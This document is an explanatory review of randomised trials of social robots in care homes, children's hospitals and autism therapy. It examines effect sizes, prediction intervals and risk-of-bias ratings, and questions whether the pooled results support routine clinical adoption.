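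People with advanced dementia often cannot say how much something hurts, so observers look for signs such as grimacing or groaning. A resident absorbed in the robotic seal PARO may show fewer of these signs because she is in less pain or because she is distracted. The fall in medication is more persuasive, since staff gave medication in response to what they saw across the whole day. But the staff knew who had PARO, and with 43 people the margin of error for g is about 0.6 either way. The trial also did not compare PARO with a plush toy or a visitor.

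In Blanchard's back-pain trial, working with the robot neither improved pain or disability nor measurably worsened them. Kim and Jeon's pooled result for stress and pain, which a later section examines, combines too many kinds of distress to show whether robots help with chronic pain.

### Exercise, frailty and falls

Wilson, Boright and colleagues (2023) tried a robot-led version of the Otago Exercise Program in *Effect of Robotic Delivery of Physical Activity and Fall Prevention Exercise*. The program is a set of strength and balance exercises that reduces falls when a physiotherapist supervises it. Five people aged 66 to 83 came to a university building three times a week for four weeks. NAO led the exercises, and Pepper then accompanied a 15-minute walk.

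People controlled both robots. NAO's operator triggered each exercise from the same room, although the researchers did not tell participants this. Pepper's operators used a virtual-reality headset in another room, and health professionals supplied its encouragement and jokes. Pepper rolled more slowly than the participants walked, so it mostly encouraged them as they passed. Another member of staff stayed within arm's reach and held a safety belt.

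The results differ depending on which outcome one looks at:

- **Adherence** was good. One person attended all 12 sessions, three attended 11 and one attended seven. Participants received $10 a visit, which may have helped.
- **Movement quality** depended on the staff. NAO could not tuck in its chin properly or stay upright on one leg, so a person had to demonstrate those exercises. Its joints overheated and it sometimes fell over. The researchers left out some exercises, including heel-to-toe standing, because NAO could not do them.
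- **Function** gave a mixed picture. Average walking speed rose from 0.74 to 0.91 metres per second, a change large enough to matter to an older person. Standing up from a chair five times took slightly longer, at 15.2 seconds against 14.3, and participants swayed a little more when standing still.
- **Falls** were not an outcome.

The pilot had five participants and no comparison group, so the faster walking could have come from the exercise, practice at the test or chance. The changes in scores were also unreliable. One participant's confidence that she would not fall dropped by nearly 13 points on one questionnaire and rose by nearly 11 on another. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the programme "has the potential to reduce fall risk", but that potential comes from the Otago exercises, and the pilot could not show that a robot delivers them as well as a physiotherapist.

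The study also did not compare the robots with an exercise video, but the researchers asked participants how they thought the two compared. Before the programme, participants expected a robot to be more effective than a video, but afterwards they rated it slightly less effective. By the end, they also disagreed that they would rather exercise with a robot than with a person. They still thought that using a robot was better than exercising alone, so robots may be most useful to people who have neither a class nor a therapist.

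One participant benefited most from the blood pressure checks that staff did before each session. A reading was so high that staff cancelled two sessions until a doctor had adjusted the person's medication. A robot coach in someone's home would need to do the same check, or a person would have to do it first.

Showing that robot-led exercise prevents falls would take a far larger trial than any of the exercise studies described here. If 30 in every 100 older people fall during a year and the programme reduces this to 20, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the studies measured whether the exercise affected falls. The section on injury covers whether a robot can itself cause a fall.

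Frailty is a decline in the body's reserves that leaves an older person more vulnerable to illness, disability and falls. Pollak's randomised trial, with 220 people, is the largest to measure frailty, and Kim and Jeon report that it found no significant change in social frailty (p = 0.42) or physical frailty (p = 0.99). If the groups were equal in size, the trial could have missed only a small effect. But it tested a robotic pet, which offers company and does not lead exercise, and it measured frailty with a questionnaire. The result is good evidence against buying a robotic pet to make someone less frail, but it does not show whether a robot that gets people to do strength training several times a week would reduce frailty.

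### Measuring frailty is not treating it

Robots have done better at testing people's movement than at improving it. In *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, called Temi, guided 81 older adults in a Barcelona hospital through standard tests. These included holding a balance position for ten seconds, walking four metres and standing up from a chair five times, which together give a score from 0 to 12, with a low score suggesting frailty. They also did the Timed Up and Go test, which involves standing up, walking three metres, turning round, walking back and sitting down. Taking more than 20 seconds indicates an increased risk of falling.

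The robot explained each test aloud and with pictures or a video. A separate camera and a powerful computer timed each attempt by tracking 38 points on the person's body, and an occupational therapist timed the same attempt with a stopwatch. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of times scored 0.97 for walking, 0.94 for standing up from the chair and 0.98 for Timed Up and Go.

Agreement on the balance score was much worse, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Twenty of the 81 participants held on to a chair placed there for safety. The therapist failed them, but the camera system did not detect the hold and passed them. The system also reported a loss of balance in some people who were standing steadily, partly because dark trousers or skirts made their legs harder to track. Passing people who held the chair is the more worrying error, because a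 fall-risk test should find people who need that support.

The therapist had to step in for 17 of the 81 participants. Some couldn't hear the instructions, two lost count of how many times they had stood up, and two with cognitive problems needed guidance throughout. Civit and colleagues think a more adaptable robot could prevent most of these interruptions. For now, their health professionals want the robot used only under supervision, so it does not free the therapist to do something else.

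A robot that tests people also has to behave differently from one that coaches them. Civit and colleagues removed spoken feedback from the chair test after a pilot because encouragement, though welcome in an exercise session, could change how well people performed.

A Timed Up and Go result, however accurate, probably won't improve a patient's mobility unless it leads a therapist to prescribe exercises or a doctor to review their medication. Civit and colleagues did not study whether the scores changed anyone's care, or whether patients with poor scores went on to fall. More frequent testing could help a clinic that has therapists ready to act on the results, but a clinic with a long waiting list for physiotherapy would mainly add more people to it.

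## Do robots help children in hospital and autistic children?

A robot in a children's hospital may have only a few minutes to help a child through something frightening, so it doesn't matter if the child is bored with it the next day. Kim and Jeon suggest that the novelty effect, a weakness in care-home programmes that last months, may even help during a single procedure. An autistic child may practise with a robot every week for months, and that practice is worthwhile only if it makes life with other people easier.

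### Needles

Distraction shifts a child's attention from something unpleasant, such as a needle, to something pleasant, such as a game. According to *The Effect of Robot-Led Distraction during Needle Procedures on Pain-Related Memory Bias*, the distraction should be highly engaging and stronger than the pain. A robot that asks a riddle and waits for the answer should therefore work better than one that only waves. Reducing pain during the procedure matters because children who feel more pain are more likely to remember the needle as worse than it was.

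Ali's trial, in a Canadian children's emergency department, randomly assigned 86 children aged 6 to 11 who needed a tube inserted into a vein to standard care or to distraction by a humanoid robot. Nearly all had numbing cream first. Distress, scored from the children's behaviour, averaged 0.78 with the robot and 1.49 without it, which Kim and Jeon convert to an effect size of 0.37 (P = .047). The children also rated their own pain lower with the robot (median 2 against 4), but this difference was not significant. Parents in the robot group were less anxious afterwards, and 95% were very satisfied with how staff had managed the pain, against 72% in the other group.

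The effect on distress is less certain than the P value suggests. With about 80 children, the 95% confidence interval around 0.37 runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.81, so it just includes zero. The standard deviation was larger than the average in both groups, so most children showed little distress and a few showed a lot. One or two more or fewer very upset children could have changed the result. One of the researchers, Tanya Beran, founded the company that makes the robot's software, but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

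Beran also led an earlier trial with 57 children aged 4 to 9 who were being vaccinated. The robot distracted one group before, during and after the injection, while the comparison group received usual care from a nurse. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* reports that children and nurses rated the pain lower in the robot group, and that this group showed less distress.

In a third Canadian trial, Lee-Krueger's, the robot made no significant difference. Of 103 children aged 4 to 12 who were about to have surgery, some spent about ten minutes with the small humanoid robot NAO, which greeted them by name and taught them deep breathing. The children rated their pain while staff inserted the tube at 2.74 with the robot and 2.76 without it. Parents, a research assistant and the anaesthetist saw no significant difference either, according to *Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving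 Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety* (Kauppinen, Forsman and colleagues, 2026).

The most likely explanation is timing. Lee-Krueger's robot taught children a technique in advance, which they then had to remember while frightened, whereas Beran's robot was still talking when the needle went in. But all three trials compared the robot with standard care, so none tested whether it distracts children better than a cartoon on a phone.

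A newer type of robot uses AI to adapt its behaviour to each child. SickKids' *Canada-UK AI Robot Study* describes a randomised trial of such a robot in two Canadian children's emergency departments. The project has not yet announced results.

### Before and after surgery

Much of children's fear of surgery comes before the operation, on the way to the operating theatre or when an anaesthetist holds a mask over their face. In *Preoperative anxiety management in children*, Franconi had the robot NAO accompany children having minor operations at an Italian hospital. It talked to them, explained the anaesthetic, and pretended to blow into a mask like theirs. Observers rated each child's facial expression, voice, activity, interaction and cooperation, giving a total score from 5 (calm) to 25.

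The children with NAO scored 6 when they had their calming medicine, and the others scored 12. During the anaesthetic, the scores were 6 and 10. These are big differences, but the 60 children were assigned by the day of the week, so the two groups may have met different staff. The observers could also see the robot, so they knew which children had it.

Kauppinen and colleagues searched for every trial of this kind and found seven studies with 663 children. They could pool only two, both by Kasimoglu at the same dental clinic in Istanbul, with 302 children. Children pointed to one of five faces, from happy to fearful. After treatment, those who had a robot chose a face about half a step happier on average (0.51, confidence interval 0.23 to 0.78). Before treatment, the difference was 0.25 and not significant.

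The review found little or no effect on pain, fear or stress, but this finding is based on very few studies. Only Lee-Krueger's trial measured pain, and only one of the dental trials measured stress, using an enzyme in saliva.

Topçu's trial in Turkey may be the most useful to a hospital with a small budget. Two hours after day surgery, 84 children had to get up and walk. Half walked with a robot as well as a nurse and their parents, and their anxiety afterwards was lower, at 2.74 against 4.50, an effect size of about 0.6. The robot was a Silverlit Macrobot, a toy for children aged five and over that follows its user, carries objects and repeats sounds. Topçu tossed a coin each week to decide which group that week's children joined, which is weaker than randomising each child. If the result holds up, a ward may not need a humanoid robot to help children get up and walk after surgery.

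### Waiting in the emergency department

Rossi, Santini and colleagues (2022), in *Using the Social Robot NAO for Emotional Support to Children*, tested the robot with children waiting to see a doctor in L'Aquila, Italy. Almost all had minor problems, and none was having a needle at the time. For 15 minutes, 32 children played with NAO, 31 played with a nurse who had colouring books and toys, and 31 waited with their parents. The nurse group controlled for the effect of attention, which most hospital trials don't do.

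The NAO robot asked each child's name and age, then chose songs, jokes and riddles to suit. When it misheard because of background noise or unclear speech, a doctor typed the child's answer into a hidden computer, so the robot was partly operated remotely.

The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, in the children's saliva. Cortisol fell from 3.50 to 1.87 nanograms per millilitre in the robot group, fell slightly in the nurse group and hardly changed in the children who waited with their parents. Kim and Jeon calculate an effect size of 2.36, by far the largest in their review.

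The robot may well have calmed the children, since their heart rate followed the same pattern as their cortisol, but probably by less than the effect size of 2.36 implies. The body normally needs about an hour to clear half the cortisol in the blood, even if it stops releasing more, but these children's levels fell by nearly half in about 25 minutes. Rossi and colleagues did not ask the children how anxious they felt, to avoid delaying treatment, so it is unclear whether the children noticed any difference.

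Of the 36 families who refused to take part, 15 did not want their child to interact with the robot, NAO, and another eight thought their child already spent too much time with electronic devices.

### A robot bear, a bear on a screen and a plush bear

Huggable is a robotic teddy bear with animated eyes on a screen. In *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children*, Logan (2019) randomly assigned 54 inpatients aged 3 to 10 at Boston Children's Hospital to Huggable, a similar bear on a tablet, or an ordinary plush bear that a staff member in the room moved like a puppet.

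A specialist in the corridor spoke for Huggable in a voice that software made more childlike, sang nursery rhymes and played "I Spy". According to MIT News' *Study*, an article on the trial, a specialist also operated the tablet bear, which had the same gestures. Because a person did the listening and thinking for both bears, the trial is one of the fairest tests of whether a physical body adds anything.

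Children in hospital responded clearly better to the social robot Huggable than to a plush bear, but not clearly better than to a tablet. Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress* reports that 93% of the children who met Huggable called it fun and 92% wanted to play with it again, compared with 75% and 63% for the plush bear. Responses to the tablet were similar to those for the robot. Children also reported happier feelings with Huggable than with the plush bear, and made the most joyful remarks to the robot. Wristband measurements of signs of stress, such as sweating, did not differ significantly between the three groups.

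The percentages come from very few children. The researchers assigned 18 children to Huggable but left five out of the analysis because the robot malfunctioned, the child refused to wear the wristband or took it off, or the child was afraid of the robot. With 13 children left, each one counts for nearly 8 percentage points. Leaving out frightened children also makes the robot look more popular than it was.

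Parents joined in more when the robot was there, although nobody had asked them to. The researchers had not planned for this benefit. Similarly, residents with dementia in the Norwegian PARO groups smiled more at each other over the weeks.

Other hospital robots also get a mixed reception. In *The pilot study of group robot intervention on pediatric inpatients*, Tanaka, Makino and colleagues (2021) watched 127 children with chronic illnesses meet the robotic dog aibo on a ward in Tokyo. About two-thirds of the children's expressions were positive and about a quarter were negative or inappropriate. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the children would have responded better to another visitor.

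### When the child has a job to do

In the trials described so far, the children mostly had to endure something or wait for it. In *Evaluating the Role of a Socially Assistive Robot*, Kitt, Crossman and colleagues (2021) put 70 healthy children aged 7 to 10 in a harder situation. Each child had three minutes to invent the ending of a story, then had to tell it to two judges in lab coats while being filmed, and then do difficult mental arithmetic. Half of the children had PARO, the robotic seal, with them throughout.

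Positive mood, on a scale from 5 to 25, fell by 3.28 points in the children with PARO and by 0.06 points in the others. Kim and Jeon give this an effect size of −0.52, which means the robot did harm.

But both groups finished at 16.2 points. The PARO group had started higher, at 19.4 against 16.4, before any child had met the robot. After Kitt and colleagues adjusted for the starting scores, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.29). PARO therefore appears to have neither helped nor harmed the children, and the groups did not differ in negative mood.

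In an earlier experiment by the same group, children met a robot after a stressful task. Their positive mood rose more than that of children who were given the same robot switched off or who just waited, although anxiety and cortisol did not change. So a robot may be better at cheering a child up afterwards than at supporting one who is trying to concentrate. Kitt and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits the way distraction works, because a child doing sums in front of judges has to stay focused on the task.

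### Why use a robot with an autistic child?

Autism is a lifelong difference in development that affects how a person communicates and relates to others. It often comes with intense interests, repeated movements and a strong need for predictability, but people are hard to predict. A therapist who says "hello" ten times will say it slightly differently each time, with a different facial expression, and an autistic child may struggle to tell which differences matter.

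*Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for adding the NAO robot to an established therapy. A robot can repeat a greeting in exactly the same way, and it can leave out most of what a human face does, so that the child has one cue to notice, such as a turn of the head. Some autistic children pay more attention to a robot than to a human trainer, and many find robots appealing, which may make them keener to practise.

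The main weakness of this argument is that if a robot helps because it is simpler than a person, a child who has learned to respond to it has still not learned to deal with the part of human behaviour they found difficult.

### Prompt, response, reward

Pivotal response treatment is a play-based behavioural therapy. It works on a few abilities, such as the motivation to communicate and starting interactions, in the hope that progress in these will spread to other skills. The therapist follows the child's interests and repeats a short three-step sequence.

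Suppose that a child likes watching NAO dance, and that the goal is for the child to ask for things in two words.

1. **Prompt.** The therapist, who controls the robot, makes it get the child's attention and then stop, so that there is a reason to ask. If the child says nothing, NAO gives a hint, and then a stronger one.
2. **Response.** The child says "dance more", or makes a good attempt at it.
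3. **Reward.** NAO dances straight away. The reward is the thing the child asked for, not a sweet or a sticker, because that is how asking works outside therapy.

For other children, the goal might be to ask for help, ask a question, or protest. The therapist can make the hints weaker as the child improves.

### The Dutch trial

Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues randomly assigned 81 autistic children aged 3 to 8 to three groups, and 73 of the children started treatment. One group had pivotal response treatment for 20 weeks. The second had the same treatment, but with the NAO robot for the first 15 minutes of each of the 14 sessions that parent and child attended together, or three and a half hours in all. After those 15 minutes, the parent practised the same technique with the child without the robot while the therapist coached. The third group had the clinic's usual treatment, a serious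 alternative that included family therapy, social skills groups and medication.

The table gives the percentage of children who improved on each measure. On the parent and teacher measures, a child counted as improved if their score on a 65-question form about social behaviour improved by more than a quarter. Follow-up was 12 weeks after treatment ended.

| Who judged, and when | With NAO | Same therapy without NAO | Usual treatment |
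|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, end of treatment | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| Parents, follow-up | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| Teachers, end of treatment | 43% | 13% | 18% |
| Teachers, follow-up | 37% | 17% | 22% |
| Psychiatrists who did not know the group, follow-up | 71% | 48% | 46% |
| Clinician who did not know the group, end of treatment (lower severity of autism symptoms) | 64% | 14% | 22% |

The NAO group did best in every row, but the differences were significant only in the clinician's assessment and in the parents' ratings at follow-up, where NAO had a large advantage over the same therapy without it (d = 0.88).

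These results are the most encouraging in this part of the field, but there are several reasons for caution. Parents knew whether their child had been working with a robot. Only one therapist, who was also a lead author, learned to operate NAO, so comparing the two therapy groups partly means comparing that therapist with colleagues. The therapy without a robot did no better than usual treatment, which is odd if NAO worked by strengthening that therapy. In parents' reports, the gap between the groups appeared only after the sessions had ended, when nobody controlled what other help the families were getting.

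The parents' skills do not explain the gain. At the end of treatment, researchers filmed parents playing with their child and scored how well they used the technique. No parent reached the 80% standard, and parents in the NAO group averaged 20%, compared with 36% in the group without the robot.

### Smaller trials, and what the robot was compared with

The table lists the smaller trials with a clear comparison group. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes Marino's trial, *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* describes So's robot dramas, and *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes Zheng's trial. Yun's trial is in Kim and Jeon's review. The newest trial, *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* (2025), involved children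 who speak few or no words.

| Trial | Children | Robot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marino | 14 | NAO in group therapy, 10 sessions | The same group therapy without NAO | Understanding of emotions improved more with NAO |
| 2025 trial | 37, aged 4 to 12 | NAO in therapy, 12 weekly sessions | Standard speech therapy | About two and a half times as many children improved, averaged over several measures of speech |
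| Yun | 15 | iRobiQ, a small wheeled robot | A therapist | Eye contact rose by a similar amount in both groups |
| So's dramas | 23, aged 4 to 6 | Role-play with NAO and adults, over 9 weeks | A waiting list | More attempts to share attention, and better ratings from parents |
| Zheng | About 20 toddlers | NAO leading games about following a gaze or a point | A waiting list | Some improved and others got worse |

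A waiting list is the easiest comparison for a treatment to outperform, because the children on it get no extra attention. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) make this point about research on therapy animals in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*. They gave one comparison group sessions with a robot dog so that those children had an equally interesting visitor.

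Marino's comparison is much stricter because both groups had the same therapy, but with seven children in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large effect. In the 2025 trial, the children's requests during sessions also rose, from 6.8 in the first session to 16.7 in the twelfth. That is an achievement for a child who barely speaks, but a count during therapy does not show whether the child also asks for things at home.

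Kim and Jeon report three more trials. In So's other trial, children produced more gestures after training with NAO (g = 1.07, P = .01). In Kumazaki's trial, a small humanoid called CommU improved joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person, for example by following their gaze to a toy; also g = 1.07, P = .01). In Holeva's trial with NAO, scores on a general scale of autism symptoms improved about equally in both groups (P = .16). Kim and Jeon accepted comparisons ranging from a waiting list to equal time with a therapist, but they do not specify in their results which comparison each of these three trials used, so the two large effects are hard to interpret.

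The methods were often weak as well. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* found nine autism trials up to 2019. None reported that an independent person did the randomisation, and only three had assessors who did not know which group each child was in. A later section examines the pooled result for children's social skills.

### Do the skills carry over to people?

A child who learns to look where the robot NAO points may not do the same with people. To find out, researchers need to test the child with a person, preferably an unfamiliar one, with no robot in the room, and repeat the test weeks later. Many studies instead measured progress during the robot sessions, and Kim and Jeon consider it unresolved whether such skills carry over to people.

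The Dutch trial comes closest to answering whether the effects carry over to people. The clinician's assessment, in the last row of the first autism table, is a standard diagnostic test in which an adult plays and talks with the child, with no robot involved, and rates what the child does. The large difference in favour of the NAO group is therefore evidence that some effect carried over to interaction with a person. Parents also rated their child's behaviour with people rather than with robots.

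In the same trial, however, the researchers also counted how often each child started an exchange unprompted while playing with a human therapist, which was the skill the sessions trained. Both therapy groups improved, with no significant difference between them at the end of treatment (p = 0.30). A separate report on the trial by De Korte, which Kim and Jeon include, found that children in the NAO group started exchanges more often, but the difference was only borderline significant (g = 0.52, P about .05). If NAO had a strong effect on this skill, it should have been easier to see.

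So's study of robot dramas adds some evidence that robots can help autistic children. One month after the last session, the trained children made more attempts to share attention with an adult than the children on the waiting list did. But the trained children had rehearsed with human experimenters as well as with the robot NAO, so the gain may have come from practising with people. Earlier studies that compared therapy with and without a robot found no extra gain from the robot, though they had only three to six children each.

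Some skills probably carry over from robot sessions when adults deliberately help the child transfer them. In the Dutch sessions, the child practised with NAO for 15 minutes and then with a parent for the remaining half hour. There is much less reason to expect carry-over when a school or family leaves a child to play with a robot alone. Repeating the Dutch trial with ten therapists operating the robot instead of one would give better evidence on this than another small trial with a new robot.

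### Should a child learn to look "normal"?

In several of these trials, an increase in a child's eye contact or gestures counted as a success. Many autistic people and some researchers object to that goal. Eye contact can be uncomfortable or even painful for autistic people, and some find it harder to listen while looking at someone's face, so a child staring at the floor may be paying close attention. They argue that rewarding the child for looking up teaches them to hide discomfort for other people's convenience, and that keeping this up for years is exhausting.

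Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other, which he called the "double empathy problem". If he is right, training only the child addresses one side of the misunderstanding, and some of the money spent on robots might do more good if spent on teaching classmates and teachers how autistic children communicate.

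The objection also applies to how the trials measure success. The Dutch trial's form for parents and teachers includes questions about restricted interests and repetitive behaviour. A child who stopped talking about trains or flapping their hands would score as improved, even if they were no happier.

Defenders of the training reply that communication skills are useful to the child and not just pleasing to adults. A child who can point can get a drink without screaming for it. Joint attention helps young children learn words by showing them which object an adult is naming. The goals in the Dutch trial included asking for help and protesting, and a child who can protest is better able to refuse things, including therapy.

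This reply is convincing for requests, protests and shared attention, but weak when eye contact is itself the goal. The objection therefore applies most strongly to Yun's trial, which used the frequency of eye contact as an outcome. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by asking autistic adults to help choose the goals, and by measuring whether a child gets what they ask for or is less distressed at school. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues also recommend letting children and parents choose between therapy with and without the robot, and recording their reasons.

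## What do the trials show together, and how far can they be trusted?

Most of the trials described so far were too small to settle much on their own. Pooling them can help, and Kim and Jeon published the widest attempt in June 2026. They searched five databases and two trial registries up to 29 April 2026, read through 8,497 records and kept 34 reports of randomised trials, with 2,476 people in 17 countries. Sixteen reports concern humanoid robots such as NAO, 11 the robotic seal PARO, and seven other robots.

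Earlier reviews had mostly covered one group of patients or one robot. Kim and Jeon put care-home residents, autistic children, children in hospital and stroke patients into the same analysis. They pooled numbers from 20 of the reports and described the other 14 only in words, in some cases because the same people already appeared in another report.

### Seven pooled results

The table gives the pooled effect for each outcome. Positive numbers favour the robot.

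| Outcome | Trials (people) | g (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 (650) | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Agitation | 4 (484) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 (620) | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Quality of life | 5 (472) | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
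| Cognitive function | 4 (461) | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |
| Stress and pain | 6 (504) | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Social and communication skills | 5 (151) | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |

Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms is statistically significant. All seven averages favour the robots, which is mildly encouraging, but the averages are not independent because they share trials. The Spanish nursing-home trial contributes to five of them, and three other trials contribute to four each.

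Some of the averages also combine trials that hardly belong together. The effects in the stress and pain pool range from 2.36, in a trial of children waiting in an emergency department, to −0.52, in a trial of healthy children doing a stressful task. The depression pool includes autistic children and children with learning disorders. In the cognition pool, the one large effect comes from Karner's trial of stroke patients with neglect, while the three trials of memory and thinking in older people found no significant difference. Averages of such different trials can't be expected to predict what a robot will do for a particular patient.

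### What a new care home could expect

The prediction interval is the relevant figure for a single care home because it accounts for both the uncertainty in the trials' estimate of the average effect and the variation in the true effect from place to place.

prediction interval = g ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects between trials, which Kim and Jeon estimate at 0.088. The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 when there are few trials, and for six trials it is 2.57.

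1. The confidence interval is 0.81 wide, so it extends about 0.405 either side of the average. Dividing by 2.57 gives a standard error of 0.158.
2. The square of 0.158 is 0.025. Adding the variance between trials, 0.088, gives 0.113.
3. The square root of 0.113 is 0.336, and 0.336 × 2.57 is 0.86.
4. The range is therefore 0.44 − 0.86 to 0.44 + 0.86, or −0.42 to 1.30.

For a care home with many agitated residents that is considering buying a robot, the best single estimate of the benefit is 0.44. But if true effects roughly follow the bell-shaped curve this formula assumes, there is about a one in eight chance that the robot would do nothing for symptoms in this home or make them worse, and about a one in four chance that the effect would fall below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small benefit. The real odds are probably worse, because these are calculated as if the trial results were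 accurate.

More trials of the same kind would not help this manager much. Over three-quarters of the 0.113 comes from differences between places, so even if researchers knew the average exactly, the range would still run from about −0.14 to 1.02. It would help to know why the robot worked better in some homes than in others, but six trials are too few to show that. It makes sense to borrow or hire a robot before buying one. A single home's records would soon show whether residents ignore the robot or staff leave it in a cupboard, though they could not reveal a small effect on symptoms.

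### How firm is the one significant result?

Kim and Jeon repeated the pooling for neuropsychiatric symptoms six times, leaving out a different trial each time. The result stayed significant only when they left out the Spanish trial, which raised the average to 0.54 (0.11 to 0.97). In the other five runs the interval included zero, with P values between 0.051 and 0.095.

Losing significance in five of six runs is less serious than it sounds, because the result was barely significant with all six trials. The lower limit was only 0.03, and with five trials the multiplier t rises from 2.57 to 2.78, so almost any omission would push the interval past zero. The average changed less. Without Petersen's American trial of PARO, for instance, it fell from 0.44 to 0.40. A conclusion that depends on P being 0.04 rather than 0.06 was not strong even before any trials were left out.

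As mentioned earlier, it is also unclear whether anxiety scores in Petersen's trial rose or fell. They changed by 2.5 points with PARO and 0.55 without it. Kim and Jeon treated both changes as falls, which is probably right. They checked how the pooled average changes when the trial is left out, but not how it changes if the sign is wrong. The published figures give an effect of about 0.7. If it were −0.7, the pooled average would drop to roughly 0.25.

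A bigger difficulty is that the six trials measured different things. Three used the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a questionnaire covering the whole range of symptoms. The Australian and Norwegian trials contributed agitation scores, and Petersen's contributed anxiety scores. Kim and Jeon also used the same scores from those three trials in the agitation pool, so the first two rows of the table partly repeat each other.

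This helps to explain why Fan and colleagues, in their 2025 analysis of dementia trials, found the opposite pattern, with a significant effect on agitation and almost none on neuropsychiatric symptoms overall. The two reviews give similar estimates of the effect on agitation, 0.36 and 0.32, and Romeo and colleagues list an earlier analysis by Ong that found 0.38. Although these reviews share trials, they suggest that the average benefit for agitation in the published trials is about a third of a standard deviation. Kim and Jeon used only the Australian trial's comparison with usual care, so their pooled benefit does not show that a robot does more than a plush toy.

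The two reviews differ most in the width of their intervals. For agitation, Fan and colleagues report 0.17 to 0.56, and Kim and Jeon report −0.07 to 0.71. Fan and colleagues assumed that all four of their trials shared one true effect. Kim and Jeon allowed the effect to vary between trials and used the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction, which widens the interval when there are few trials. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty in four trials that differ in country, staffing and severity of dementia.

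Results in this field depend heavily on the choice of method, as the first version of Kim and Jeon's review shows. That manuscript, submitted in March 2026, covered the same 34 studies and 2,476 people. It reported significant effects on five of the seven outcomes, rated the certainty for some of them as moderate, and concluded that the findings supported bringing care robots into services. During peer review, Kim and Jeon changed the pooling method, removed repeat reports of the same people from the pools and checked the numbers against the full papers. The average for social and communication skills stayed at 0.45, but its interval, which had been 0.14 to 0.76, widened to −0.52 to 1.42. The published version concludes that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical adoption. The March version is still online, but Kim and Jeon have since replaced its results.

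### How good are the trials?

Kim and Jeon rated the trials with RoB 2, a standard tool for judging the risk that flaws in a trial's design or conduct biased its result. They rated none of the 34 reports as low risk, 30 as raising "some concerns" and four as high risk. The main reason is that trials cannot hide from participants or staff whether a robot is being used.

Gou and colleagues, who pooled trials of robots and other conversational technology for older people, also used RoB 2 and rated most of their eight trials as low risk. The two reviews share only one trial, the CARESSES study of Pepper in care homes, so better trials could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Under RoB 2, reviewers consider whether the person judging the outcome knew which treatment the participant received, and whether this knowledge could have influenced the judgement. In several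 of the trials, older people rated their own mood on a questionnaire, knowing whether they had spent six weeks with a robot. To rate such a result as low risk, reviewers must believe that this knowledge could not have affected the answers.

Loveys, Prina and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, were harsher than Kim and Jeon. They rated every cluster trial in their review as high risk, including the Australian and Norwegian PARO trials, whose main reports Kim and Jeon placed in the middle category. They worried that when trials randomise whole care homes, staff who already know their home will get the robot may put forward the residents most likely to enjoy it. In the Australian trial, Moyle and colleagues kept the allocation from staff, residents and families until after the first measurements, which should have prevented some of this.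 Loveys and colleagues also objected to missing data and selective reporting, and the Australian staff questionnaires did have many gaps.

This kind of disagreement is older than the RoB 2 tool and has evidently continued with it. *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the tool (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019), reports that users of its predecessor were unsure whether an unblinded trial should automatically count as high risk, and that reviewers agreed only moderately in their judgements.

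Kim and Jeon also gave each report a single rating. The guidance for the tool, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* by Higgins, Savović and colleagues, specifies that each assessment should concern one result. Minozzi (2022) found that many reviews make the same mistake. A robot trial can contain both good and poor measurements, and a single rating hides the difference. In the Dutch autism trial, for example, parents knew whether their child had worked with NAO, but the psychiatrists who rated the same children did not.

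Most of the trials are also small. The median trial analysed 62 people. With 31 in each group, the margin of error for g is about 0.5 either way, and the true effect must be about 0.7 for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only four of the 34 reports describe trials that enrolled more than 200 people, and three of those cover the same Australian residents. The only two large trials are therefore the Australian one and Pollak's trial of a robotic pet, which found no effect on frailty.

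Repeat publication is common. The 34 reports come from about 27 separate groups of people, and seven of the reports come from the Australian and Norwegian PARO trials. Publishing several papers from one trial is legitimate, since one may cover sleep and another cost. Kim and Jeon sensibly counted each group of people only once in each pool. Readers who count papers instead can get the impression that PARO has a much broader base of evidence than it does.

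The trials are also short, whereas a care home that buys a robot will presumably want to use it for years. Nine of the reports describe a single session, and the last measurement in most of the others came when the sessions ended, at 16 weeks or earlier.

Only two of the 34 reports describe trials in the community or at home. Kim and Jeon note that effects there were smaller and less consistent. They also found that acceptance was generally higher where a facilitator supported the sessions. Their results provide very little evidence about a companion robot such as ElliQ, which a person uses alone, without a facilitator.

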